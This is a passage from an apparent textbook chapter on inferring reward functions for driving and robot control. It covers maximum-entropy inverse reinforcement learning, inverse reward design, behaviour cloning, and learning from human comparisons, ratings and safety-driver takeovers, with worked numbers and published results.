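Following the gradient gives the same answer step by step. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that half the drivers take each shortcut. Over one trip through each junction, that gives 3.5 minutes saved and 1 turn, while the recorded drivers average 4.19 minutes and 1 turn. The first update therefore raises only the weight on minutes. If that weight becomes 0.1, the model predicts that 62% of drivers take one shortcut and 55% take the other, for a total of 4.21 minutes saved and 1.17 turns. The minutes nearly match, but there are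 too many turns, so the next update lowers the weight on turns. The updates continue until both averages match those of the recorded drivers.

The junctions also have to differ enough. With 100 recorded trips at each, the standard error of the turn weight is about 0.4. If the second shortcut had saved 4 minutes instead of 2, the standard error would have been about 1.4, more than half the weight. A designer who can choose what to record should look for trips where the faster route has more turns, and where the time saved per extra turn varies between trips.

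The ratio between the weights determines which routes a reward-maximising controller chooses. If drivers were more consistent and took the shortcuts 88% and 12% of the time, both weights would double, but a turn would still count as much as 3.5 minutes, so the routes would stay the same. The size of the weights matters once the designer adds a hand-written term, such as a collision penalty, to the inferred ones.

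### The weight on crashes

Recordings without collisions can't determine how large an inferred reward's collision penalty should be. If collisions are a feature, their average in the demonstrations is zero. As long as the model assigns collisions any probability, the gradient for their weight is negative, so every update increases the penalty and no finite value is large enough. In practice, a regularization term that the designer chose limits the size of the weights and stops the growth. If the routes under consideration never include a collision, the gradient is zero and the weight stays at its initial value.

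Either way, the recordings show that people avoid crashes, but they don't show how much delay people would accept to avoid one. The calculation of kilometres per crash from the section on hand-written rewards is still necessary.

### Planning inside every update

The model's expected features are easy to calculate for two routes, but a street grid of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, and many more with detours. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. A backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each road segment, the combined weight exp(θ · f) of all the ways to continue. Comparing these weights gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass then starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate how many times a driver is expected to use each segment. The learner has to repeat both passes after every update to θ, because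 the turn probabilities depend on it.

Some earlier methods model each turn separately, with a probability that depends on the best route that follows it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One splits off at the first junction, while the other two share a road and divide later. These methods give the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, although a driver has no reason to prefer the first. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

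The method has trouble with loops, which allow routes of any length. Longer routes are less probable, but there are more of them. If every junction offers three ways on, the number of routes triples with each added segment, and the sum Z becomes infinite unless the reward for each segment is below about −1.1 (minus the natural logarithm of 3). Barnes and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the training error when rewards came close to zero, and managed the problem by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

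### Taxi routes and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues described each road segment with 22 features covering its type, speed, number of lanes and the turns at its end. The road network had over 300,000 segments. They learned the feature weights from 20% of the cleaned trips, about 1,850, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their origins and destinations.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
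|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn by turn, using its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Modelling people's preferences gives a modest gain over assuming they take the fastest route, because they mostly do take it. To save computing time, the team compared each demonstrated route only with other reasonable routes.

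Barnes and colleagues worked with about 200 million road segments and 110 million training trips. They divided the world into regions, learned a separate reward for each, and merged segments where a driver has no choice of direction. They also simplified the model of the driver, which considers every route for the next ten segments, as maximum entropy does, and then assumes the driver follows the best one. The simplified model trained 70% faster than maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may plan this way too, looking closely at the next few turns and roughly at the rest. The final global model still took 1.4 years of GPU time to train.

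Barnes and colleagues compared the learned reward with a hand-written one, which added tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. For cars worldwide, accuracy rose from 42.8% with the hand-written reward to 49.6% with the learned one. For mopeds and scooters in nine test cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, though there the hand-written reward had done slightly worse than travel time alone. The paper reports these as relative gains of about 16% and 24%, which correspond to about 7 and 11 percentage points.

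Much of the improvement came from giving every road segment its own adjustable reward. For cars in the nine cities, a weighted sum of features reached 45.5%, a neural network 46.3%, and a weighted sum plus segment rewards 49.3%. Combining the network with segment rewards gave 50.3%. The choice of inverse reinforcement learning algorithm mattered far less; the new one beat the next best by about 0.2 points.

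Those segment rewards can correct errors in the map instead of representing preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed, so routes planned with the hand-written reward took a long detour. The learned model gave the gated segment a large bonus, which cancelled the error and is useful to drivers there.

### Rewards for driving and robot arms

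In *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving*, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note that most earlier work on inferring driving rewards used weighted sums of hand-designed features, and that such sums are hard to apply in cities. A five-metre gap is fine in slow traffic but dangerous at speed, and a weighted sum can express this only if the designer includes a feature that combines gap and speed. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues instead represent the reward with a neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty.

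In tests on nuPlan with both replayed and reactive traffic, the method clearly outperformed a baseline with the same policy network and was competitive with the best existing planner. The complete system also refines each planned trajectory by numerical optimisation for safety, legality and comfort, so the learned reward is only one of its safeguards.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learn a reward for robot arms from only five demonstrations. Their method, FLORA, assumes that a successful demonstration makes progress over time and searches for a formula that tracks that progress. It is not inverse reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because it does not try to infer the reward the demonstrator was maximising.

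Software first tracks points on the gripper and the objects in the video, discarding colour, lighting and background. A language model then writes short programs that compute progress from the positions of these points, and an optimiser tunes the programs' thresholds and weights. The system scores each program on whether it identifies the stage of the task correctly, whether its progress estimate rises during the demonstrations, and how often the resulting shaping rewards are non-negative. The language model uses these scores to revise its programs. This takes one to eight hours per task, without moving the robot.

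The robot then trained on a success signal from a classifier, plus potential-based shaping from the learned formula. After 20 minutes, it succeeded in 20 of 20 trials at both opening a box and inserting a peg. With the best competing learned reward it succeeded in 8 and 5 trials, and with the success signal alone it never succeeded. After an hour of training to unscrew a light bulb, it succeeded in 9 of 20 trials with FLORA and in none with the other rewards. The policies also started from their own demonstrations, 20 for the bulb and five for each of the other tasks. With new boxes, a shifted box or a different camera angle, the same box-opening reward led to 15 to 20 successes in 20 trials after half an hour of training.

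One of the tests addresses the lack of failures in recordings. Xu and colleagues replaced the short program with a neural network trained on the same tracked points. The network followed progress in new successful attempts with a correlation of 0.99. But it was worse at ranking successful, partial and random attempts, where agreement with the simulator's reward fell from 0.80 with the program to 0.60 with the network. The network had learned only from successes and, unlike a program that measures the distance from peg to hole, had no built-in way to recognize failure.

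Variety mattered here, as it did at the two junctions. On one simulated task, with objects in unfamiliar positions, the ranking agreement was 0.92 when the five demonstrations covered the full range of positions, 0.71 when they covered half the range, and 0.17 when they covered an eighth.

FLORA's formula assumes that progress never has to reverse. If a peg jams, the robot should pull it back and try again, but the shaping reward penalises that movement. Xu and colleagues also claim that their shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. As an earlier section explained, this guarantee requires the potential to be zero when an episode ends. Their shaping includes milestone bonuses that the robot keeps even if it later drops the object. Depending on how the program treats the end of an attempt, the robot may therefore learn to prefer reliable partial success. The guarantee also depends on how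 accurately the classifier identifies success.

### Mistakes, habits and other cities

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer a reward from human driving, which is imperfect. The maximum entropy model handles random lapses well because it allows for some poor choices, but it can't detect a fault that most drivers share. If nearly everyone follows too closely on the motorway, the learned reward will be higher for following closely. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with FLORA, which did well when three of its five demonstrations were noisy. When all five were noisy, its ranking agreement in unfamiliar positions fell to 0.13.

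A designer can discard bad recordings or choose better drivers. Barnes and colleagues did a good deal of cleaning, but they still expect their model to learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want. Recordings of taxi drivers may also show the routes that are best for the driver rather than the passenger.

The effect of habit is harder to remove. Suppose drivers at the two junctions favour the main road because they know it, and this familiarity adds 1 to its reward. The equations become 5a + b − 1 = 1 and 2a + b − 1 = −1. The reward per minute is still 0.67, but the penalty for the turn is now 1.33, equivalent to 2 minutes instead of 3.5. Both explanations fit the recorded choices perfectly. To distinguish them, the designer needs data from a familiar route with a difficult turn, data from visitors who know neither road, or people's direct comparisons of the routes, which the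 next section describes.

The Google Maps data has a version of this problem. The trips come from people who were using navigation, so a driver who simply followed the suggested route looks like one who preferred it. Because an existing routing system made those suggestions, the recordings partly reflect that system's rewards as well as the drivers'.

Abbeel and Ng took reinforcement learning to be founded on the idea that a reward is the most transferable description of a task. The results on transfer are mixed, and a learned reward seems to transfer mostly where its features keep the same meaning. Barnes and colleagues tested each region's reward in other regions and found that accuracy fell. This may be partly because local tastes really differ, and partly because roads with the same description are not alike everywhere. The rewards for individual road segments can't transfer at all, because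 each applies to only one segment. FLORA's rewards transferred to new boxes and camera angles, but the boxes all had the same kind of hinge.

### A hand-written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a kind of behaviour, and it can be used to infer what the designer wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as inverse reward design. Their starting point is that a designer chooses a reward with certain conditions in mind, so it is a good guide to what the designer wants only in those conditions.

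Let w be the true weights and w̃ the weights the designer wrote down. The model assumes

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · μ(w̃))

where μ(w̃) lists the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the conditions the designer considered, and β says how carefully the designer chose. In words, people tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour where they try them out. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each set of true weights. The assumption fits the trial-and-error tuning behind the driving rewards in an earlier section.

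Suppose a designer gives a car a reward of 1 per minute saved and tests it only on dry roads. The reward has no term for flooding, but because no test involved a flood, the true weight on flooding is as uncertain as it was before the tests, say equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The car then finds a flooded shortcut that saves 4 minutes. The shortcut is worth 4 under the written reward and 4 on average over the three possible weights, but −6 in the worst case, so a planner that guards against the worst case takes the longer route.

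Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, where the robot avoided lava that its designer had not foreseen. The same caution would keep a car off a road with an unfamiliar but harmless surface, so the car needs a person it can ask or a way to learn that the surface is safe. The car also needs a feature that indicates flooding, because the planner will treat water as familiar if the sensors report it as ordinary road.

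### When copying is enough

A designer who has recordings of a person doing the task can skip the reward and train a network to predict what the person did in each situation. This is called behaviour cloning, and it needs neither a planner nor a list of features. There is little reason to use a harder method if the task is short, the goal is fixed, the recordings cover the situations that will arise, and matching the person is good enough.

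A cloned policy is less reliable in states the person never visited. A small steering error takes the car slightly off the demonstrated path, where its next prediction is more likely to be wrong, and the errors build up. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the number of bad steps can grow with the square of the task's length. If a cloned policy errs on one step in 10,000, the bound allows about one bad step in a task of 100 steps, but 3,600 on our drive of 6,000 steps. An inferred reward helps here if the car can practise in a simulator, because a reward for staying in lane still gives a useful signal when the car has left it. Alternatively, an expert can supply the right action in the states the learner reaches, but this again takes a person's time.

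Copying an expert's exact trajectory is even worse. Abbeel and Ng point out that it would fail on a motorway because the traffic is different every time.

A reward is also more compact than a policy when the destination changes from trip to trip. On a map of 1,000 segments with three exits each, a table of rewards has 3,000 entries, while a policy table covering every destination has 3 million. Barnes and colleagues could compute and store the reward of each segment once, then use an ordinary route-finding program for every request.

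For driving, the evidence is mixed on whether training on a reward beats imitation. Gao and colleagues' policy crashed far less often than methods that only imitated, but on Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark an imitating planner scored almost as well as the one trained on a reward. Both rewards were hand-written. A designer who already has recordings can first train a policy to imitate them and test it in simulation. If the policy fails only after drifting off the recorded path, a few corrections may take less work than producing a reward function.

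## Asking for comparisons, ratings or interventions

Recorded trips could not show whether drivers avoided a difficult turn because they disliked it or because they knew the main road better. A designer can find out by showing people both routes and asking which they would rather take. People can also rate a stretch of driving, or take the wheel when they find the driving unacceptable. To turn any of these responses into a reward, a program needs a model of how people respond.

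### From a comparison to a reward

Most work on comparisons uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip A is

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the sigmoid of the difference R_A − R_B. The learner looks for the step rewards that make the recorded answers most probable.

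Suppose two clips are identical except that at one step the car in clip A drives smoothly and the car in clip B brakes harshly. If people prefer A 95% of the time, the harsh brake is worth ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, less than the smooth step. The smooth step could be worth 1 and the brake −1.9, or 0 and −2.9. Adding a constant to every step adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so comparing such clips cannot determine the constant.

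The constant added to each step's reward matters if the controller can affect how long an episode lasts. A car that gets 1 for every smooth step can raise its total by prolonging the drive, while one that gets -1 can do so by ending the drive early, perhaps in a crash. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, avoided the problem by giving all episodes the same length, and shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. Real drives vary in length, so the designer has to set the constant another way, for example by giving a parked car zero reward. Comparing clips of different lengths could also determine the constant, but only if people judge each clip's total quality rather than its average.

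The model must also allow for slips. Under the formula, a person facing a reward difference of 10 should choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong key more often. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This reduces the penalty for failing to predict such a slip from 10 to 3, so one careless answer distorts the learned reward much less.

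### From a rating to a reward

The simplest way to learn from ratings is regression, which adjusts the step rewards until their sum over each clip matches the clip's score as closely as possible. This treats scores as amounts of reward that can be added across clips. Suppose a rater scores every 30 seconds of driving from 1 to 5. A ten-minute drive with a 3 for every clip totals 60, while a five-minute drive over the same route with a 4 for every clip totals 40. The slower, worse drive gets the higher total unless the designer subtracts a baseline from every score, such as the score of a barely acceptable clip.

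Regression also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. An ordinal model drops this assumption and learns where the boundaries between the ratings lie. With five levels there are four thresholds, c₁ to c₄, and

P(rating of k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(R − c_k))

With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a clip with a total reward of 0 receives a 3 about 46% of the time, a 2 or a 4 about 22% each, and a 1 or a 5 about 5% each. The learner can fit higher thresholds for a strict rater instead of attributing that rater's low ratings to bad driving, provided that raters score similar mixtures of clips. But adding the same amount to every clip's total and every threshold leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if clips are of equal length, the constant added to the reward at each step is as uncertain as it was with comparisons.

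### One hour of a rater's time

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among five equally likely ratings carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. The table assumes that clips last 30 seconds, each answer takes five seconds, and the rater watches the two clips of a comparison one after the other.

| Answer | Time per answer | Answers in an hour | Most bits per minute |
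|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level rating | 35 s | 103 | 4.0 |
| Thumb | 35 s | 103 | 1.7 |
| Comparison | 65 s | 55 | 0.9 |

These figures are upper limits that assume raters make no mistakes and use all the answers equally often. If 95% of clips get a thumbs-up, each rating carries at most 0.29 bits, or about half a bit per minute.

Comparisons do badly here mainly because watching the clips takes so long. Showing them side by side would raise the ceiling to 1.7 bits a minute, if the rater can follow both. Ranking also gets more information from the viewing time. Four clips have 24 possible orders, so a ranking can give up to 4.6 bits. If the rater spends two minutes watching and 15 seconds sorting, the ceiling is 2.0 bits a minute. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) used rankings in this way and obtained 1,429 distinct pairwise preferences from 56 racing time trials.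 Raters can also be asked how much better one clip is, on a scale from 0 to 1, as in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

Shorter clips help most. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds per comparison. At four seconds each, a person can provide up to 15 bits a minute. But people needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip, so the team chose the shortest clip for which this was true. A designer who cares about tailgating needs longer clips, because two seconds may not show whether the car is falling back.

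### How noise can reverse the order

A comparison that is wrong 10% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, or 0.49 bits a minute with the timings above. For a rating, if both the quality of the clips and the rater's errors follow a bell curve, the information is at most

½ log₂(1 + (spread in quality)² / (spread of errors)²)

This falls below 0.49 bits a minute when the spread of the errors is more than about 1.4 times the spread in quality. Comparisons are then the better use of the hour, although their maximum is less than a quarter as high.

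Whether comparisons are better than ratings depends on where the rater's errors come from. If a rater's standards drift during the afternoon, the drift affects both clips in a comparison equally and cancels out. If the rater instead misjudges each clip independently, perhaps because they cannot see what matters, a comparison contains two such errors. If these errors were 1.4 times the spread in quality, the comparison would be wrong about 31% of the time, and ratings would remain the better choice.

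Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured both kinds of answer in seven experiments. Each had 100 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A random draw decided whether a participant gave numbers or chose the larger of two items. To make the errors comparable, the team turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. Five of the experiments had known answers:

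| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

In the other two experiments, which asked for opinions about advertising taglines and search results, people disagreed slightly less when they compared items than when they scored them. Differences in how strictly participants scored do not explain the scoring errors, because each pair of scores came from the same person. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by first giving each a number.

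The times are for the whole task, so they may exaggerate the advantage of comparisons. If each of the ten photographs appeared in only one pair, the participants made five comparisons at about six seconds each, but ten age estimates at seven seconds each. The tasks also didn't involve video, where comparisons add viewing time because there is a second clip to watch.

Shah and colleagues also prove that the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate for both methods as answers are added, so the better method is the one with less noise per answer. They recommend first measuring this noise on a few items whose true values are known. For driving, a designer could make such items in a simulator by adding a harsh brake to an otherwise identical clip.

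Analysing comparisons requires every item to be linked to every other through a chain of comparisons. If raters compare night drives only with night drives and day drives only with day drives, there is no way to tell from their answers which group is better.

### Comparisons in games and simulated driving

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. People compared pairs of clips from a policy's recent behaviour, a neural network learned to predict the reward from their answers, and the policy trained to maximise the predicted reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. For seven Atari games they used 5,500 comparisons per game, with more mixed results. The comparisons took people between 30 minutes and five hours per task.

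In Enduro, one of the games, the player has to overtake other cars. Random exploration seldom leads to overtaking, so the standard algorithm learned little from the game's own score. People tended to prefer any clip in which the car was catching up, and the policy trained on their answers did better. They were judging the car's position at the end of the clip as well as what happened during it, which resembles the reward shaping described in an earlier section. In another experiment, the researchers themselves answered about 1,300 comparisons to teach the car to keep level with the others. It did so for much of each episode, though less reliably when the background changed.

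The team also tested when to ask for comparisons. If they all came from the start of training, the network learned only part of the reward, and the policy exploited what the network had missed. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. A designer should therefore save some of the rater's hours for behaviour that appears later in training.

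Christiano and colleagues compared training on comparisons with training on clip totals, using labels from a program that knew the true reward instead of from people. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely. In the Atari games, where only the sign of each reward counted, neither was consistently better. Because the labels contained no human error, the experiment measures only how easily a network learns from each kind. The team also chose comparisons because people give them more consistently than scores, which they observed but did not measure.

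In the same year, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used comparisons to learn a reward for simulated driving. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed, lane position and distance to other cars. A person watched two trajectories and picked one, and each choice made some combinations of weights less likely. The program then designed the next pair to rule out as many of the remaining combinations as possible, whatever the answer. If every answer ruled out half of the remaining combinations, ten answers would leave about one in a thousand of the original ones.

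People can't always keep up this rate, because the most informative pairs are often close calls. Christiano and colleagues selected pairs on which the predictions of several reward networks differed, and found that on some tasks this worked worse than random selection. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes query selection as a key part of these methods that needs more research.

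### Waymo's rated trajectories

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, chose ratings for its public dataset of rare and difficult traffic scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. In each, a labeller finds the earliest moment when the car visibly has to make an important decision. A model proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, and a program reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The labeller picks three of these, at least one of which must be good.

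Each trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The rater may deduct more if several faults occur together. This scheme should reduce differences between strict and lenient raters, though Xu and colleagues don't report how well the raters agreed.

A planner will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated trajectories, so a formula extends the scores to its output. If the plan is close enough to a rated trajectory with score s, it receives s. Further away it receives

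s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the deviation divided by the permitted deviation, lengthways or sideways, whichever ratio is larger. At speeds above 11 metres per second, a plan may be up to 1 metre to the side after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. Suppose a plan is 1.5 metres to the side of a trajectory with a score of 9, at both times. It receives 2.8 for the first and 9 for the second, an average of 5.9. At each time the best match among the three trajectories counts, and no plan receives less than 4 overall.

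The minimum score of 4 suits a benchmark better than a reward. A plan that hits a pedestrian gets 4, and so does a safe plan that no rater considered. Suppose a planner can either drive on, which scores 10 if it doesn't crash, or brake unnecessarily, which scores 9. If a crash scores 4, driving on has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. Like the hand-written rewards in an earlier section, the score therefore needs a separate crash penalty before it is used to train a car for the road.

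Several teams have trained planners on the dataset. Three of them built on the same family of language models:

| Planner | Reward in the final training stage | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Rater score | 7.99 |
| HMVLM | None | 7.74 |
| AutoVLA | Closeness to the recorded drive | 7.56 |

The ranking suggests that training on the ratings helps, but the planners also differed in their other training data and in how they reasoned about a scene. Of the three, only Poutine was trained on the measure that decided the ranking. Waymo released ratings only for the 479 validation segments, so an outside team had at most 1,437 scores to learn from. Across 19 submissions, how closely a planner matched the recorded drive was only mildly related to its rater score, which supports paying for ratings in scenes where several manoeuvres are reasonable.

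### Preferences in recent driving systems

People can also rank risk more easily than they can measure it. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) recommends comparisons because calibrated risk scores are hard to obtain. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators choose the more ethically appropriate of two simulated drives, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a reward.

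Many newer systems skip the reward model and train the policy on the preferences directly, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. A common method is direct preference optimisation. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward of a trajectory with

β log(π(trajectory) / π₀(trajectory))

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy before this stage, and β sets how far the two may differ. Training then raises the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the other. This saves a training stage, but leaves the designer without a separate reward function to inspect or to reuse with another controller.

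Several of these systems use no human comparisons. *STAGE* (2026) learns driving styles from comparisons generated by a set of rules, as a cheap substitute for human judgements. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an automatic evaluator and two score thresholds to sort individual trajectories into good and bad examples, then trains on them with a method that doesn't need pairs. The resulting policy can learn only the criteria built into the rules or the evaluator, so calling those criteria preferences may mislead a buyer.

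*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes inferring comparisons from a passenger's emotions. It assumes that the passenger prefers whichever of two trips had the higher average emotion score, so the passenger doesn't have to remember and compare whole trips. The passengers in its experiments were simulated, and their preferences never changed. A real passenger might be upset by a phone call, and the program would wrongly attribute that emotion to the driving.

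### Learning to drive from takeovers

A safety driver gives feedback by intervening, without answering any questions. Kendall and colleagues trained a small electric car on 250 metres of private road, rewarding it for the distance it covered before the driver took over. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the driver intervened or the car exceeded 10 km/h.

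With a compressed version of the camera image as input, the car learned to drive the whole stretch without a takeover in 11 training episodes. These took 15 minutes and covered less than 200 metres. Learning from the raw image took 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the driver still had to take over once in the test. A car that simply drove straight needed 11 takeovers on the same road, so the task did require steering. (These are the best results for each method.)

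The takeover carries no penalty. The car loses only the distance it would otherwise have covered, which is almost nothing near the end of the road. Because the discount factor is 0.9, the blame falls mainly on the last few decisions before a takeover. That suits lane-following, where the steering error comes just before the takeover, but not a wrong lane choice made several minutes earlier.

Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving. In this experiment, the usual reason was that someone else wanted to use the road. The driver could then give an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the earlier version of the policy.

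Kendall and colleagues point out that the signal weakens as the car improves. Suppose a program records whether the driver took over in each half minute. At six takeovers an hour, this record carries at most 0.57 bits a minute. At one takeover in ten hours, it carries about 0.02 bits a minute, roughly a thirtieth as much.

### Costs that build up before a stop

The most direct way to turn a takeover into a step reward is to give −1 to the step just before it and 0 to all others. *RLIF* (2023) likewise derives its reward from the expert's decision to intervene, and does not require the expert to be nearly perfect at the task. But people often react to a whole stretch of behaviour. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined real interventions and found that takeovers followed periods in which the robot had stopped making progress or was losing ground, while its latest action was about as good just before a takeover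 as at other times.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a passenger whose irritation accumulates. Every step has a hidden cost c, and the passenger stops the car at step h with probability

1 / (1 + exp(b − (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h)))

where b is the passenger's patience. Let b be 10, and suppose that each harsh brake costs 4 and everything else costs nothing. After one harsh brake the chance of a stop is 0.25% per step, so the car drives on for another 400 steps on average. After two it is 12%, and the stop comes within about eight steps, even if the car has driven perfectly since. A rule that blames the last step would punish good driving.

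The learner looks for the costs that make the observed stops most probable. Every step without a stop also counts as evidence, so this method gets far more data than one answer per episode would provide. As with thumbs, however, the learner can't tell how much a harsh brake cost where the curve is nearly flat. The fitted costs are also in units of irritation and don't show how many minutes of delay a passenger would accept to avoid one harsh brake.

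The team tested the method in a driving game that rewards overtaking. Five people watched recordings of good and bad drivers and stopped the recording when they felt continual discomfort, which produced 512 stops. A model trained on these stops then simulated the passenger. A policy that ignored the stops earned 4.9 on average, one with a fixed penalty for each stop earned 7.4, and one that learned the hidden costs earned 8.3. Subtracting the learned costs from the reward at every step raised the average to 11.8, but the same change lowered the result from 8.7 to 6.0 in a version of the game with artificial stops.

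Passengers also forget, so the practical version of the method adds up costs over only the last 30 decisions. In the test with human stops, doubling this window made almost no difference, while halving it reduced the average from 8.3 to 7.2.

### Corrections in robot training

A takeover also shows what the person would have done instead. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built HIL-SERL around these corrections and did not penalize takeovers. The reward comes from a classifier that uses camera images to output 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Training the classifier takes about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, which an operator can collect in around five minutes.

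The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and watches the robot practise. When it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo, the operator guides it with a hand-held controller. The program stores these corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from that store. The other half comes from a second store, which holds the robot's own attempts and a copy of the corrections. The operator intervenes often and for long periods early in training, and later only briefly.

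With HIL-SERL, the robot reached a 100% success rate on every task, including inserting a memory card and assembling a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. At 20 dollars an hour, supervision for a typical task would cost 20 to 50 dollars. Policies trained to imitate people succeeded 50% of the time on average and took almost twice as long per attempt. For most tasks, these policies had as many training episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections.

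To find out how much the corrections contributed, Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that leaves little time to intervene. Corrections seem to matter most when a robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees, and a designer can save the operator's time on very short tasks.

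The operator can also help too much. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long periods and finishing the task, because the program then overestimates how likely the earlier states were to lead to success. If a robot fumbles for ten seconds before a person completes the job, the fumbling appears to have led to the success.

### Nervous drivers and averted crashes

Two people watching the same car will take over at different moments. In *MILE* (2025), a person intervenes only if their own action seems considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. A simple version of this model is

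P(takeover) = Φ(value of own action − value of expected robot action − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is the effort or reluctance involved in intervening. Suppose the person's action is better by 1. A nervous driver with c = 0.5 takes over 69% of the time, and a relaxed one with c = 2 only 16% of the time. A learner that counts takeovers will conclude that the car drives four times as badly with the first driver. As with raters, assigning drivers to routes at random keeps this difference from looking like a property of the route.

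The formula depends on what the person expects the robot to do, so the number of takeovers can change even when the driving doesn't. A driver who has come to trust the car may look away or wait longer before taking over, and the resulting drop in takeovers would look like an improvement in the driving.

Once the driver takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done. Suppose that 10 out of 100 takeovers prevented a crash and the other 90 were unnecessary. The log records them all the same way. Giving each one the full penalty for a crash overstates the danger tenfold and makes the car too cautious. If the penalty is small, it understates the danger in the 10 cases where the driver prevented a crash. A simulator can replay the scene without the takeover, but only with recorded traffic that cannot react to the car.

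The opposite error, failing to take over when the car is driving dangerously, leaves no record. A car that passes a parked van too fast to stop for a child stepping out from behind it will rarely alarm the driver, because there is rarely a child. Training on takeovers therefore removes behaviour that frightens people, but not dangerous behaviour that looks safe.

A designer can reduce these errors by having someone review each takeover afterwards. At one takeover every ten minutes, watching a 30-second clip and answering one question adds about 6% to the driver's hours, though the reviewer still has to guess what would have happened without the takeover. The designer can also schedule the corrections. In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), people corrected a simulated car's steering at regular intervals. Scheduled corrections cover ordinary driving as well as emergencies and don't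 depend on how nervous the person is, but the designer can no longer infer from their timing when the car was driving badly. On a real road, the safety driver would still have to intervene in emergencies.

The table compares the main types of feedback, using 30-second clips and five seconds per answer (15 seconds for a ranking).

| Feedback | Effort | Information | Typical error | Suitable task |
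|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level rating | 35 s per clip | Up to 4.0 bits a minute | Standards differ between raters and drift | Behaviour that raters can judge by written rules |
| Thumb | 35 s per clip | Up to 1.7 bits a minute | Nearly every clip gets the same answer | Tasks with a clear line between acceptable and not |
| Comparison | 65 s per pair | Up to 0.9 bits a minute, far more with very short clips | Mistakes on close pairs; no zero point | Comfort, style and other qualities that are hard to put a number on |
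| Ranking of four clips | 135 s per set | Up to 2.0 bits a minute | Rater forgets the earlier clips | Recordings of several policies on the same route |
| Takeover as a cost | None beyond the safety driver | About 0.6 bits a minute at six an hour, falling as the car improves | Timing depends on the driver; averted outcome unknown | Early training on a machine that needs a supervisor anyway |
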